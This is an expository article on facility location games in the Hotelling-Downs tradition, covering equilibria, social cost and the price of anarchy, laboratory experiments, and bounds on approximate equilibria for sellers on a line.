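# Facility location games: how the rule for choosing a facility shapes equilibria and social cost

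## What a facility location game is

A facility location game is a mathematical model in which several players compete to attract as many users as possible by choosing where to put a facility, which may be a shop, a pharmacy or a party's position on the political spectrum. Each player's result depends on where the others locate, so the model belongs to game theory, the study of decisions that affect one another. Economists have worked on such games since 1929, and political scientists and computer scientists have since taken them up under different names. *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (Anshelevich, Lin and Prisament, 2026) treats "competitive facility location game", "Voronoi game" and "Hotelling-Downs game" as essentially synonymous.

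The name also covers problems of cost sharing and of choosing a site when users may lie. In *On Pure and (approximate) Strong Equilibria of Facility Location Games* (Hansen and Telelis, 2008), players pay to connect to a facility and split the cost of opening it. In *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (Gruszecki and Anshelevich, 2026), a central mechanism picks a site from the locations that users report, and some of those reports may be false.

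### Two sellers on a street

Two ice-cream sellers each pick a point between 0 and 1 on a street of length 1, with users spread evenly along it. They sell the same ice cream at the same price. The sellers are the players, and each tries to maximize her payoff. Her payoff is her share, the fraction of all users she attracts.

An attraction rule sets which facility, or mix of facilities, each user goes to, and so determines the shares for a given placement. Under the classic nearest-facility rule, every user goes to the closest facility, however far it is. If the sellers are at 0.2 and 0.6, the halfway point is 0.4, so the left seller gets the users from 0 to 0.4 and the right seller gets the rest, for shares of 0.4 and 0.6. If the left seller moves to 0.5, the halfway point shifts to 0.55 and her share rises to 0.55. The extra 0.15 comes entirely from her rival, since every user was already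 being served.

Tied users split evenly. On the street, two sellers at different spots tie only for users at a single point, which doesn't affect either seller's share, but two sellers at the same spot tie for every user who comes there, and each gets half. Ties matter more on a road network, where a whole stretch of road can be equally far from two sites. In *Location Games on Networks*, Fournier and Scarsini (2016) divide tied users equally among the tied locations, then divide each location's users equally among its facilities. For example, if some users are equally far from a corner with two shops and a corner with five, half of them go to each corner. Each of the two shops gets a quarter of these users, and each of the five gets a tenth.

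### Stable placements

In a pure equilibrium, no player randomises and none can gain by moving while the others stay put. Sellers at 0.2 and 0.6 are not in equilibrium, because the left seller gains by moving to 0.5. With two sellers and evenly spread users, the only pure equilibrium has both sellers at the middle of the street.

In a mixed equilibrium, the players choose their locations at random according to fixed probabilities, and no player can raise her average share by choosing differently. Mixed equilibria can exist where pure ones do not. Random choice is hard to picture for a pharmacy with a ten-year lease, though, and much of the literature covers only pure equilibria.

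A weaker requirement is that a placement be almost stable. Bhaskar and Pyne (2025), in *Nearly Tight Bounds on Approximate Equilibria in Spatial Competition on the Line*, use the notion of an ε-equilibrium, a placement in which no player can raise her share by more than ε. If two sellers stand at 0.2 and 0.6, the left seller does best by moving just to the left of her rival and taking almost 0.6, a gain of nearly 0.2. The right seller does best by moving just to the right of 0.2 and taking almost 0.8, which is also a gain of nearly 0.2. The placement is therefore a 0.2-equilibrium, which is not very close to a true equilibrium. Other authors state the slack as a factor, so that in a 1.08-approximate equilibrium no player can increase her payoff by more than 8 per cent. Bhaskar and Pyne study approximate equilibria because a missing equilibrium hardly matters if some placement comes very close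 to being one, whereas if every placement is far from stable, equilibrium is probably the wrong tool for predicting what players do. They also show that the details of the model matter. Their main model keeps candidates a tiny distance apart, and the guarantee they can prove changes when they let three candidates share a spot.

Some games have two stages because users also make decisions. In *Two-Stage Facility Location Games with Strategic Clients and Facilities* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2021), facilities open first, and users then choose among them, taking waiting times into account. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a placement that is stable when players correctly foresee how users will respond to every placement, including those that never occur.

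### What the placement costs users

Social cost is the total cost to users, usually the distance they travel. With sellers at $x_1, \dots, x_k$ on the street, it equals $\int_0^1 \min_i |x - x_i|\,dx$, which adds up each user's distance to the nearest seller. A stretch of users of length $d$ on one side of their seller contributes $d^2/2$. With two sellers at 0.2 and 0.6, the stretches have lengths 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the social cost is 0.14. The lowest possible social cost for two sellers is 0.125, reached when they are at 0.25 and 0.75 and all four stretches are equal. With both sellers in the middle, it is 0.25.

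Two ratios compare the social cost that selfish players produce with the lowest a planner could achieve. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst pure equilibrium divided by that of the best possible placement. The price of stability uses the best pure equilibrium instead, so it measures the loss that remains even if someone could steer the players to that equilibrium. The game with two ice-cream sellers has only one pure equilibrium, so both ratios are 0.25/0.125 = 2. Neither ratio is defined when a game has no pure equilibrium, which is one reason to establish first whether one exists.

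Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the first of these measures in 1999. In the standard form of both ratios, society's gain or loss is the sum of the players' own gains or losses. That sum is the same for every placement here, because the sellers' shares add up to 1 as long as every user goes somewhere. Both ratios therefore equal one, as Fournier and Scarsini note. The users' total cost does vary with the placement, so researchers use it to measure efficiency, even though no player in the game bears it.

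Distance is a poor measure when users may stay at home, because a placement that deters everyone who lives far away would look efficient. Researchers then use participation, the amount of user demand that the facilities serve. Suppose that no user on the street will walk further than 0.1, a limit known as the facility's reach. Sellers at 0.2 and 0.6 together serve 0.4 of the users, while two sellers in the middle serve only 0.2. Since more participation is better, Krogmann and colleagues invert the ratio, dividing the best possible participation by the participation in equilibrium. The ratio is still at least 1, and a larger number still means a worse outcome.

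### Why a pure equilibrium may or may not exist

One way to prove that a pure equilibrium exists is to find a potential function, a quantity that rises whenever any player makes a profitable move. For example, two sellers each choose between two beaches too far apart to walk between, with six users on the north beach and four on the south. If they choose the same beach, they split its users. The potential is the sum of the number of users on each beach with one seller and 1.5 times the number of users on a beach with two.

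| Where the sellers stand | Users each seller gets | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Both north | 3 and 3 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| One on each beach | 6 and 4 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Both south | 2 and 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

A seller who moves from the crowded north beach to the south goes from three users to four, and the potential rises from 9 to 10. A seller who moves from the crowded south beach to the north goes from two users to six, and the potential rises from 6 to 10. The placement with the highest potential is a pure equilibrium, because any profitable move would raise the potential further. This argument works whenever the number of placements is finite. With infinitely many, the potential may approach an upper bound that no placement reaches.

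On the street, sellers have infinitely many points to choose from, and their shares can jump. Suppose the first seller stands at 0.3. The second seller's share is 0.695 at 0.31 and 0.6995 at 0.301, and it approaches 0.7 as she moves closer to 0.3. At 0.3 itself, the two split the street and her share drops to 0.5. She has no best position, because she can always gain by moving slightly closer without reaching 0.3, so no placement with a seller at 0.3 can be a pure equilibrium for two sellers. The jump disappears only if the first seller stands at 0.5, where each side of her is worth one half, which allows two sellers to settle in the middle. With more sellers there may be no such point. The standard existence theorems of game theory do not cover payoffs that jump in this way, so Fournier and Scarsini had to construct their equilibria on networks explicitly, using properties that any equilibrium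 must have.

### Hotelling's argument and its flaw

The game goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929). In his model, two sellers choose locations on a line, which he said might be Main Street or a transcontinental railroad, and then set prices. Buyers are spread evenly along the line. Each buys one unit, whatever it costs, from the seller with the lowest total of price and the cost of carrying the goods home.

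Suppose the line has length 1 and carrying the goods costs 1 per unit of distance. If seller A stands at distance $a$ from the left end and seller B at distance $b$ from the right end, Hotelling's solution for the prices is $1 + (a-b)/3$ for A and $1 - (a-b)/3$ for B. A's profit is then $\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + (a-b)/3\right)^2$, which grows with $a$. Both sellers therefore want to move inward, and they end up close together, although the total distance buyers carry their goods would be smallest if the sellers stood at the quarter points. Hotelling considered this a flaw of private enterprise, and he saw the same tendency toward similarity in cider, in Methodist and Presbyterian churches, and in the platforms of the Republican and Democratic parties. Economists came to call it the principle of minimum differentiation.

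Fifty years later, *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that the principle does not follow. Suppose A is at 0.4 and B is at 0.6. Under Hotelling's formula both charge 1, and each sells to half the line and earns 0.5. But because the shops are only 0.2 apart, A can cut her price to just under 0.8 and make it cheaper even for a buyer at B's door to buy from her and carry the goods home. She then sells to the whole line and earns almost 0.8. If each seller is a distance $a$ from the nearest end of the line, undercutting earns close to $2a$, so the formula's prices are an equilibrium only if $a$ is at most one quarter. When the sellers are closer to the centre than that, there are no equilibrium prices unless they are at the same spot, where the price falls to zero. Hotelling moved the sellers inward using profits calculated from his formula,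 which does not give equilibrium prices near the centre. He had noticed that it failed for some locations and gave a second pair of prices for them in a footnote, but those are not an equilibrium either.

Pitchik and Osborne (1987) point out in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition* that the economist William Vickrey had found the same problem in 1964. D'Aspremont and colleagues went on to change one assumption, making transport cost grow with the square of the distance. With this change, equilibrium prices exist for every pair of locations, and each seller gains by moving as far from the other as possible, the opposite of Hotelling's conclusion.

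Much later work avoids this problem by studying fixed-price games, in which all facilities charge the same given price and players choose only their locations. Fournier and Scarsini suggest that this is realistic for newsstands, pharmacies and franchises. Fixed-price games do not describe shops that can compete on price.

Fixing the price is no restriction in politics, because voters pay no price. Downs (1957), in *Economic Theory of Political Action*, placed parties and voters on a scale from 0 to 100 and had each party seek votes as a firm seeks sales. He changed the borrowed model in two ways. Extremist voters may abstain if the two parties come to look alike, and a party may move up to its neighbour but not past it, since voters would not trust a party that leapt across the spectrum. With three firms and no such ban, Downs explained, the outer two close in on the middle one, which leaps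 to the outside, and the process repeats without end. A game with such a cycle of profitable moves cannot have a potential function, because the function's value would have to rise with every move and still return to where it began.

### What the nearest-facility rule takes for granted

Under the nearest-facility rule, users are assumed to know where all the facilities are, care only about distance, ignore crowds, and always use a facility. Most later variants drop one of these assumptions. The others change how the players earn their payoff, for instance by letting a provider quote each user a separate price.

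Users who break the first two are easy to find. A newcomer to a town may not know the nearest shop, so her choice will look partly random to a seller. In an example from Anshelevich and colleagues, someone looking for designer shoes may skip a single nearby store and go to a group of stores farther away, because she is more likely to find a pair that suits her there.

In the classic model, each user chooses a facility as if the other users were not there. Krogmann and colleagues list this among the features that make the model one-sided, meaning that only the facilities act strategically. If people dislike queues, a facility becomes less attractive as more people choose it, so its owner has to predict where queues will form to know what a site is worth.

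The last assumption has attracted the most direct criticism. *Hotelling-Downs Model with Limited Attraction* (2016) argues that a shop has no appeal for a customer who lives too far away, so a facility should draw users only from within a limited distance. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026) presents the political counterpart, a model in which each voter weighs the cost of voting against the benefit. Hotelling had already written that if buyers purchase less as the delivered price rises, a seller who moves towards her rival loses some trade from the customers she leaves behind. He concluded that she would stop at some distance from her rival, though still closer than the public interest would require.

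## Facilities on a street with evenly spread users

When every seller charges the same price and users are spread evenly along the street, all the pure equilibria can be found by hand. Eaton and Lipsey did this for any number of sellers in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered* (1975). Abba Lerner and Hans Singer had described the patterns for up to eight sellers in 1937. Two sellers have a pure equilibrium, three have none, four and five each have exactly one, and six or more have infinitely many.

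### A test for any placement

A placement is a pure equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions. Exactly two sellers must share the outermost occupied spot at each end, and no seller's share of users may be smaller than the fraction of all users who reach any occupied spot from a single side. *Multi-Unit Facility Location Games* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2016) sets out these conditions and their extension to players who own several facilities.

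The first part holds because an outermost seller who stands alone gains by moving inward. If the leftmost seller is alone, she keeps all the users to her left as she moves right, and each step wins her half a step's worth of users from her neighbour. She stays only if a second seller shares her spot, because that seller would keep all the users to their left if she moved right.

The second part holds because a seller can move next to a rival. Suppose 0.3 of all users reach some shop from its left. Any other seller can set up just to the left of that shop and take nearly all of them, because under the nearest-facility rule users choose the closest shop, however small the difference in distance. A seller whose share is below 0.3 therefore has a profitable move.

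The two conditions are also sufficient, because they rule out a gain from any move. In a gap between two neighbouring shops, a seller draws half the gap, which is what each neighbour was drawing from that side. In the stretch beyond an outermost pair, she draws less than the pair drew from it. If she joins an occupied spot, she gets at most half of its users, which is no more than the spot draws from its larger side. A seller who stands alone leaves a wider gap when she moves, but anywhere inside it she draws half its length, the same as before.

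In equilibrium, three sellers cannot share a spot, because each would get a third of its users, and one could get about half or more by stepping towards the side with more users. A pair must draw equally from left and right, since each member gets the average of the two sides and would otherwise step towards the larger one. All paired sellers have the same share $s$, since any with less would move next to a pair with more. The stretch at each end of the street therefore has length $s$, each gap between a pair and the next seller has length $2s$, no gap is wider than $2s$, and no seller gets less than $s$.

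### From two sellers to six

With two sellers, the leftmost pair is also the rightmost pair. Both sellers are therefore at the same point, which is the middle of the street because the stretches on either side of them are equal in length.

Three sellers have no equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the seller nearest each end of the street must share a spot with another seller, and three sellers can only manage this by all standing at the same spot. But then any of them could gain users by moving slightly to one side. If they start at different spots, the outer two gain users by moving toward the middle seller, until she does better by moving to the other side of one of them.

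| Move | Positions from left to right | Shares in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A 0.30, B 0.50, C 0.70 | 0.400, 0.200, 0.400 |
| A moves in | A 0.49, B 0.50, C 0.70 | 0.495, 0.105, 0.400 |
| C moves in | A 0.49, B 0.50, C 0.51 | 0.495, 0.010, 0.495 |
| B jumps out | B 0.48, A 0.49, C 0.51 | 0.485, 0.015, 0.500 |
| A jumps out | B 0.48, C 0.51, A 0.52 | 0.495, 0.020, 0.485 |

C is now between the other two sellers and will jump in turn. The middle seller gets half the distance between the other two, so she gains by jumping outside them whenever they are less than half the street apart. As the jumps move the sellers outwards, the middle seller's share grows, and then the outer two start moving inwards again. Avner Shaked found in 1982 that the game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each seller picks her location uniformly at random from the middle half of the street.

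With four sellers, Hotelling's clustering occurs only as two separate pairs. The street consists of an end stretch of length $s$, a gap of $2s$ between the pairs and another end stretch of $s$, so $4s = 1$ and the sellers stand at 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 3/4.

A fifth seller stands alone between the pairs, with a gap of $2s$ on each side of her. Then $6s = 1$, and the sellers are at 1/6, 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 and 5/6. The lone seller gets a third of all users and the other four get a sixth each, although all five face the same rules. None of the four can gain by moving. One who joined the lone seller in the middle would get half of her 1/3, which is 1/6, and one who set up right beside her would get the users on one side of her, which is also 1/6.

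With six sellers, the equations no longer determine a single placement. One family of placements has pairs at $s$ and $1-s$ and two single sellers between them, separated by a gap $g$. The lengths must satisfy $6s + g = 1$, and the test requires only that $g$ be at most $2s$, so $s$ can be anything from 1/8 to 1/6. When $s = 1/8$, the sellers stand at 1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 and 7/8. When $s = 1/7$, the single sellers are at 3/7 and 4/7. When $s = 1/6$, the single sellers meet, which gives three pairs at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. With more sellers, the placement can vary even more.

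Some blockchain designers want to let several computers, called proposers, add transactions at the same time. *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (Babel, Milionis and Xue, 2026) shows that these proposers need not scatter to be near users. Many people expect them to, because the argument that four or more sellers spread out is now common well outside economics. But a proposer also has to reach a large majority of the other proposers before a deadline, so in the paper's model a user picks the proposer with the smallest sum of two distances, from the user to the proposer and from the proposer to its nearest majority.

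Suppose all the proposers stand on one spot and one of them moves a small distance away. She is now closer to the users beyond her, but further from her majority by the same amount, so she only ties with the other proposers for those users. She becomes a worse choice for all other users. She therefore loses by moving, however many proposers there are, and Babel and colleagues prove that in equilibrium they all stay together. Pairs at the quarter points are not an equilibrium here, because they depend on a proposer winning users by moving slightly closer to them.

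### What the placement costs users

Divide each seller's users into those who come from her left and those who come from her right. With $n$ sellers there are $2n$ such stretches, some of them possibly of length zero. Each costs its users half the square of its length, so the social cost is

$$C = \tfrac12 \sum_{j=1}^{2n} d_j^2, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{j=1}^{2n} d_j = 1.$$

Evening out two unequal stretches always lowers the sum of their squares, so a planner would make all $2n$ stretches equal to $1/(2n)$ by placing sellers at $1/(2n)$, $3/(2n)$, $5/(2n)$ and so on. The cost is then $2n \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot (1/2n)^2 = 1/(4n)$.

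The cost of an equilibrium is at most twice the planner's. No stretch in an equilibrium is longer than $s$, so $C = \tfrac12 \sum d_j^2 \le \tfrac12 s \sum d_j = s/2$. Every seller has a share of at least $s$ and the shares sum to 1, so $s \le 1/n$ and $C \le 1/(2n)$. When $n$ is even, sellers reach this bound by standing in $n/2$ evenly spaced pairs.

When $n$ is odd, at least one facility must stand alone. If all the others are paired, the lone facility draws $s$ from each side, so the shares add up to $(n+1)s = 1$. In any other equilibrium with odd $n$, $s$ is no larger. The worst cost is therefore $1/(2(n+1))$, and the price of anarchy is $2n/(n+1)$. Fournier and Scarsini get the same values by comparing how unequal the stretches can be in an equilibrium.

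The best equilibrium also has a higher social cost than the optimum. The two sellers nearest each end of the street share a spot, so no users live between them, and four of the $2n$ stretches have length zero. Dividing the street evenly into the remaining $2n-4$ stretches gives a social cost of $1/(4(n-2))$ and a price of stability of $n/(n-2)$ for four or more sellers. This social cost is the same as a planner would achieve with $n-2$ sellers. The equilibrium also uses the locations that planner would choose, with two sellers at the first location and two at the last.

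| Sellers | Planner's cost | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.0139 | 0.025 | 1.11 | 2 |

On a street one kilometre long, these costs are the average user's walk in kilometres. With five sellers in equilibrium, the average walk is 83 metres, but a planner could reduce it to 50 metres by choosing their locations. If a sixth seller joins, the average walk falls to about 63 metres in the best equilibrium. In the worst, the new seller opens next to the one in the middle and the average walk stays at 83 metres.

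Nothing in the game steers sellers towards the equilibrium that is better for users, and most sellers have reason to prefer the worse one. With six sellers, the best equilibrium for users gives the four paired sellers 1/8 of the users each and the two single sellers 1/4 each. In the worst equilibrium, where users walk furthest, every seller gets 1/6, so the four paired sellers would do better there.

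### A street without ends

If the street is a loop of the same length, even spacing is an equilibrium for every number of sellers $n$, including three. Each seller gets $1/n$ of the users, and one who moves into a gap between two others gets only half of that. A planner would also space the sellers evenly, so the price of stability is 1.

The loop still has bad equilibria. Evenly spaced pairs of sellers are stable there too, and the price of anarchy is the same as on the street, 2 for even $n$ and $2n/(n+1)$ for odd $n$. With three sellers, for instance, two can share a spot with the third directly opposite. The two sharing a spot get 1/4 of the users each and the third gets 1/2. No seller gains by moving, and users travel 1.5 times as far in total as they would under the best placement.

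The ends of the street rule out an equilibrium for three sellers. They also force a pair of sellers at each end, so even in the best equilibrium users travel as far on average as they would with two fewer sellers placed optimally. Eaton and Lipsey concluded that in one dimension the nature of the space is not critical, contrary to what many earlier writers had thought. That is a fair description for twenty sellers, since users in the best equilibrium travel about 11 per cent farther than they would under the optimal placement, but a poor one for three, which have no equilibrium. On networks where several streets meet, the range of seller numbers without an equilibrium can be much longer.

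### Players who own several facilities

A player may own several facilities and care about their combined share of users, as a coffee chain does with its shops. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz found that with at least four facilities in total, such a game has a pure equilibrium if and only if no player owns more than half of them. With fewer facilities, two players with one each meet in the middle as before, but there is no pure equilibrium when three players have one each or when a player with two faces a player with one.

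Their test for several facilities requires that the placement would be stable if every facility had a separate owner, as in the test for single sellers. It also requires that no facility that stands alone has a neighbour with the same owner, and that all of a player's facilities draw equally many users.

An example shows why the neighbours matter. Six facilities at 1/7, 1/7, 3/7, 4/7, 6/7 and 6/7 pass the test for six separate owners. Now let one player own a facility at 1/7 and the one at 3/7, which together serve 5/14 of the users, or about 0.36. If she moves the first to just right of 1/7 and the second to just left of 4/7, they serve almost everyone between those two points, and her total rises to almost 3/7, or 0.43. With separate owners, the facility that moved to 4/7 would gain nothing, because the whole increase would go to the other one.

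The rule about half the facilities follows from counting. Suppose one player owns more facilities than everyone else together. At most two facilities can share a spot, so some of hers must stand alone. If $p$ of them do, each must have a rival's facility on both sides, which takes at least $p+1$ rival facilities. Each of her other facilities must be paired with one more rival facility. The rivals would then need at least one more facility than she has, but they have fewer.

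When $n$, the total number of facilities, is even and no player owns more than half of them, a stable placement is easy to build. The construction goes along $n/2$ evenly spaced spots twice, placing one facility at each spot on each pass and all of one player's facilities before the next player's. Because of the ownership limit, no player gets the same spot twice, so each spot ends up with two facilities that have different owners. When $n$ is odd, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz need a longer construction, in which the player with the fewest facilities places each of them alone.

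Two chains of equal size have only one equilibrium, even if they can randomise. Each chain puts its $k$ shops at the $k$ locations that a planner with $k$ shops would choose. The $2k$ shops therefore occupy only $k$ locations, and users' cost is twice the minimum for $2k$ shops. Six independent sellers can end up in the equilibrium with a cost of 0.0625, but two chains of three shops always end up at 0.0833.

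If two chains differ in size, the smaller one must choose its locations at random. For example, a chain with two shops puts them at 1/4 and 3/4, and a rival with one shop picks either spot with equal probability. The rival gets a quarter of the users on average. If it always chose 1/4, the larger chain could place its shops on either side and take nearly all of its users. In every equilibrium between two chains, including mixed ones, the smaller chain opens only where the larger one already has a shop, so users gain nothing from it. For three or more players, one of whom owns most of the shops, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz found mixed equilibria in some cases and left the general question open.

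### In the laboratory

Researchers have tested the game with two, three and four players, and the results become less clear-cut as the number of players grows. Brown-Kruse, Cronshaw and Schenk ran the best-known two-player experiments, published in 1993. According to the review in *The Max-Min Principle of Product Differentiation*, players who could not communicate clustered near the centre, even though the repeated game had other equilibria with much higher payoffs. When allowed to talk, they overwhelmingly settled on the quarter points. This game differed slightly from the one solved above, because locating apart can raise two sellers' joint earnings only if sales depend on distance. In the game above, the shares always sum to 1, so the sellers have nothing to gain by colluding.

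With three players, no fixed placement is an equilibrium, and the theory predicts the random placement that Shaked found. In *Spatial Competition with Three Firms*, Collins and Sherstyuk (2000) found that their subjects' choices were broadly consistent with this prediction but significantly more spread out. To explain the difference, they considered inexperience, willingness to accept nearly optimal choices, and risk aversion, and gave risk aversion the most attention.

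Risk aversion would at least push sellers in the right direction. Against two rivals who follow Shaked's equilibrium, every spot in the middle half of the street attracts 1/3 of users on average, but some spots are much safer than others. A seller at 1/4 always gets at least 1/4 of users. A seller at the centre has a rival on each side half the time and then gets 1/8 on average. The other half of the time, both rivals are on the same side and she gets about 0.54 on average. A cautious seller will prefer 1/4 to the centre, and if many sellers are cautious, their choices will spread outwards.

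The four-player game has exactly one pure equilibrium, but in *The East End, the West End, and King's Cross*, Huck, Müller and Vriend (2002) found that subjects did not converge to it. The subjects' choices clustered near the two quarter points and at the middle of the street, and the middle cluster became more noticeable over time.

The equilibrium with pairs of sellers at 1/4 and 3/4 is hard to maintain, probably because a seller loses nothing by moving to the middle, where she still gets exactly 1/4 of the users. Her former partner, now alone, gets 3/8 but can get almost 1/2 by moving to just short of the middle. The first seller's share then drops to 1/8, so she has to move again, and the same chase begins as with three sellers.

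Timing seems to matter a good deal. In *Hotelling revisits the lab*, Kephart and Friedman (2025) had groups of four play the same game in two ways. When everyone chose simultaneously in repeated rounds, the groups again failed to settle at the quarter points. When players could move at any moment in continuous time, they clearly converged towards them. One plausible reason is that in rounds all four players respond to an arrangement that no longer exists by the time their moves take effect, whereas in continuous time a seller left alone at 1/4 can respond to one rival's move before the others have moved. If so, the equilibrium should predict the locations of sellers who can move easily, such as food trucks, better than those of shops with long leases.

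## Facilities on a street with unevenly spread users

If users live unevenly along the street, two sellers still end up side by side at the median, the point with half of the users on each side, for the same reason that they stood in the middle of the evenly populated street. But users may now walk much farther than necessary. Suppose a street one kilometre long has two hamlets, each 20 metres long and home to half of the users, centred 100 metres from either end. Both sellers standing at the 500-metre mark is an equilibrium, because neither can attract more than one hamlet by moving, and the average user walks 400 metres. A planner would put a shop in the centre of each hamlet and cut the average walk to 5 metres. The price of anarchy is therefore 80, and it grows without limit as the hamlets shrink, whereas it never exceeded 2 on the evenly populated street.

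With three or more sellers, there is often no pure equilibrium whose social cost can be measured. Eaton and Lipsey warned that results for evenly spread users do not carry over to any other distribution.

### Sellers and peaks

A seller between two rivals attracts everyone from the halfway point on her left to the halfway point on her right. If she moves within the gap, this window moves half as far in the same direction and keeps its width. On the evenly populated street, the window held the same number of users wherever she stood in the gap, so she had no reason to prefer one point to another. With uneven users, she moves towards the end of the window where users are denser, and stops only where the density is the same at both ends.

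Eaton and Lipsey concluded that no pure equilibrium exists when there are more than twice as many sellers as peaks in the user density. A peak is a local maximum, which may be at an end of the street. A bell-shaped density has one peak, so three or more sellers have no pure equilibrium on it. The rule applies to densities without flat stretches. On an evenly populated street, every point counts as a peak, so the rule does not exclude an equilibrium for any number of sellers.

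The rule holds because at most two sellers can share a spot, as on the evenly populated street, and every occupied spot needs its own density peak among the users it attracts. A lone seller's window has equal density at both ends. Either it contains a peak, or the density falls inward from both ends and she gains by sliding in either direction. (Windows that end exactly on a peak need separate treatment.) If one of two sellers sharing a spot steps left, she loses users at the spot and gains users at the far left end of the stretch they serve, so the density at the spot must be at least as high as at that end. The same holds on the right, so the stretch has a peak inside it. For a pair nearest an end of the street, only the inward side matters, and the peak may be at the street's end.

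Even when no equilibrium exists, sellers may have little to gain by moving. Suppose the density of users rises steadily from 0.9 at each end of the street to 1.1 in the middle. Four sellers have no equilibrium here because the density has a single peak. But if they stand in pairs at the quarter points, the best move for any one of them is to the middle, which raises that seller's share only from 0.25 to about 0.27.

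### Conditions that were too weak

Eaton and Lipsey also listed conditions that they thought guaranteed an equilibrium, but these conditions are not sufficient. Hayashi and Tsuge (2019), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Equilibrium of the Hotelling Model*, put eight sellers on an evenly populated street, in pairs at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. This placement meets the conditions, yet a seller at 0.3 can raise her share from 0.15 to 0.2 by moving to the middle. The problem seems to be how to count the users of a pair. The pair at 0.3 draws 0.2 of all users from its right, but each seller gets only half of them. Hayashi and Tsuge's corrected conditions agree with the test in the previous section, which counts all 0.2.

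Bhaskar and Pyne (2024), in *Equilibrium Computation in the Hotelling-Downs Model of Spatial Competition*, found a different gap in Eaton and Lipsey's conditions. Their street has length 8, with two fifths of the users clustered around 1, one fifth around 4, two fifths around 7, and nobody in between. Two sellers stand at 1, one at 4 and two at 7, and each gets a fifth of the users. The seller at 4 has a window from 2.5 to 5.5, and nobody lives at either end, so a small step doesn't change her share. But if she moves to just right of the pair at 1, her window runs from 1 to 4 and holds half of the first cluster and half of her old one, which is three tenths of all users. The conditions test small steps and whether her share is less than what a rival draws from one side before she moves. They miss a long move between her neighbours, which lets her keep some of her old users. The rule about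 peaks still holds, because it uses only conditions that every equilibrium must meet.

### How close three sellers can come

The example with four sellers was nearly stable, but three sellers never are. Bhaskar and Pyne proved that, for any distribution of users, one of the three can gain at least 1/12 of all users by moving. Let the three stand at distinct spots $x_1 < x_2 < x_3$, as Bhaskar and Pyne's main model requires, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most that any of them can gain by moving. The following proof ignores the small group of users between a seller and a rival she moves right up to.

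1. The middle seller draws at most $\varepsilon$ of the users from her left. Otherwise the left seller could move up beside her, keep all her own users and take these as well. The same holds on the right, so the middle seller's share is at most $2\varepsilon$.
2. At most $3\varepsilon$ of the users live to the left of $x_1$. The middle seller could jump to just outside the left seller and take them all, and she cannot end up with more than her present $2\varepsilon$ plus a gain of $\varepsilon$. Likewise, at most $3\varepsilon$ live to the right of $x_3$.
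3. Cut the stretch between $x_1$ and $x_3$ at its halfway point. If the middle seller moved to just right of $x_1$, she would get everyone in the left half, so that half holds at most $3\varepsilon$. If she moved to just left of $x_3$, she would get everyone in the right half, so that half also holds at most $3\varepsilon$.
4. These four stretches cover the whole street, so $1 \le 12\varepsilon$.

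The bound is exact, since Bhaskar and Pyne give a distribution of users on which three sellers attain it. The middle seller gets a sixth of the users and the others get five twelfths each. For evenly spread users, the same reasoning gives a bound of 1/10, which the sellers attain at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the starting positions of the chase in the previous section.

Bhaskar and Pyne infer that any contest between three candidates is highly unstable, since modern elections are often decided by a few per cent of the vote. Their inference depends on candidates being able to jump over each other. Steps 2 and 3 both use the middle seller, and in step 2 she jumps over a rival, which Downs did not allow his parties to do. Under Downs's rule, the outer two parties can close in on the middle one until it has almost no voters and no party can gain by moving, so the contest is stable.

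### The worst distributions

On some streets three sellers cannot get close to 1/12. The hardest case is a density with as many users between one and two metres from the left end as between two and four, or four and eight, and so on through a great many doublings. The halfway point between a seller and her left neighbour is always at least half as far from that end as she is, so hardly any users live between it and her. Every seller except the leftmost therefore draws almost nobody from her left.

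Now let $m$ sellers stand on such a street, with $\varepsilon$ again the largest possible gain. Nearly all the users between two neighbouring sellers go to the left one. The right one could move up beside her, take those users and lose almost none of her own, so each of the $m-1$ gaps holds at most about $\varepsilon$. An inner seller therefore has a share of at most about $\varepsilon$. She could jump to either end, so each end stretch holds at most about $2\varepsilon$. Adding these bounds gives $1 \le (m-1)\varepsilon + 4\varepsilon$, so someone can always gain at least about $1/(m+3)$, which is $1/6$ for three sellers.

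However the users are spread, three sellers can always be placed so that none of them can gain more than 1/6 of all users by moving. Two sellers stand at the points that divide the users into thirds, and the third seller stands between them, where she draws exactly 1/6 of all users from one side. She could get at most 1/3 of users anywhere else, so moving gains her at most 1/6. Each of the other two already has at least 1/3 and can add at most 1/6 by moving.

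With more sellers, any street has a placement from which no seller can gain much by moving. The $m$ sellers stand at points that divide the users, rather than the street, into $m+1$ equal groups. Wherever a seller moves, all the users she gains belong to a single group, so she gains at most $1/(m+1)$ of the users.

| Sellers | Largest gain with equal groups, or thirds for three | Gain that the worst street forces | Average share |
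|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.020 |

Bhaskar and Pyne read these bounds as showing that the game grows more stable as sellers join, which is true in absolute terms. But the average share shrinks as fast as the possible gain from moving, and with 50 sellers on the worst street someone can still gain about as much as an average seller has. A gain that size would double an average shopkeeper's trade, and she would surely move. Bhaskar and Pyne prefer the absolute measure because small shifts in location change it only slightly, and they leave bounds on the proportional gain as an open question. The worst street is an extreme construction, so the gains on a real street are probably well below these figures.

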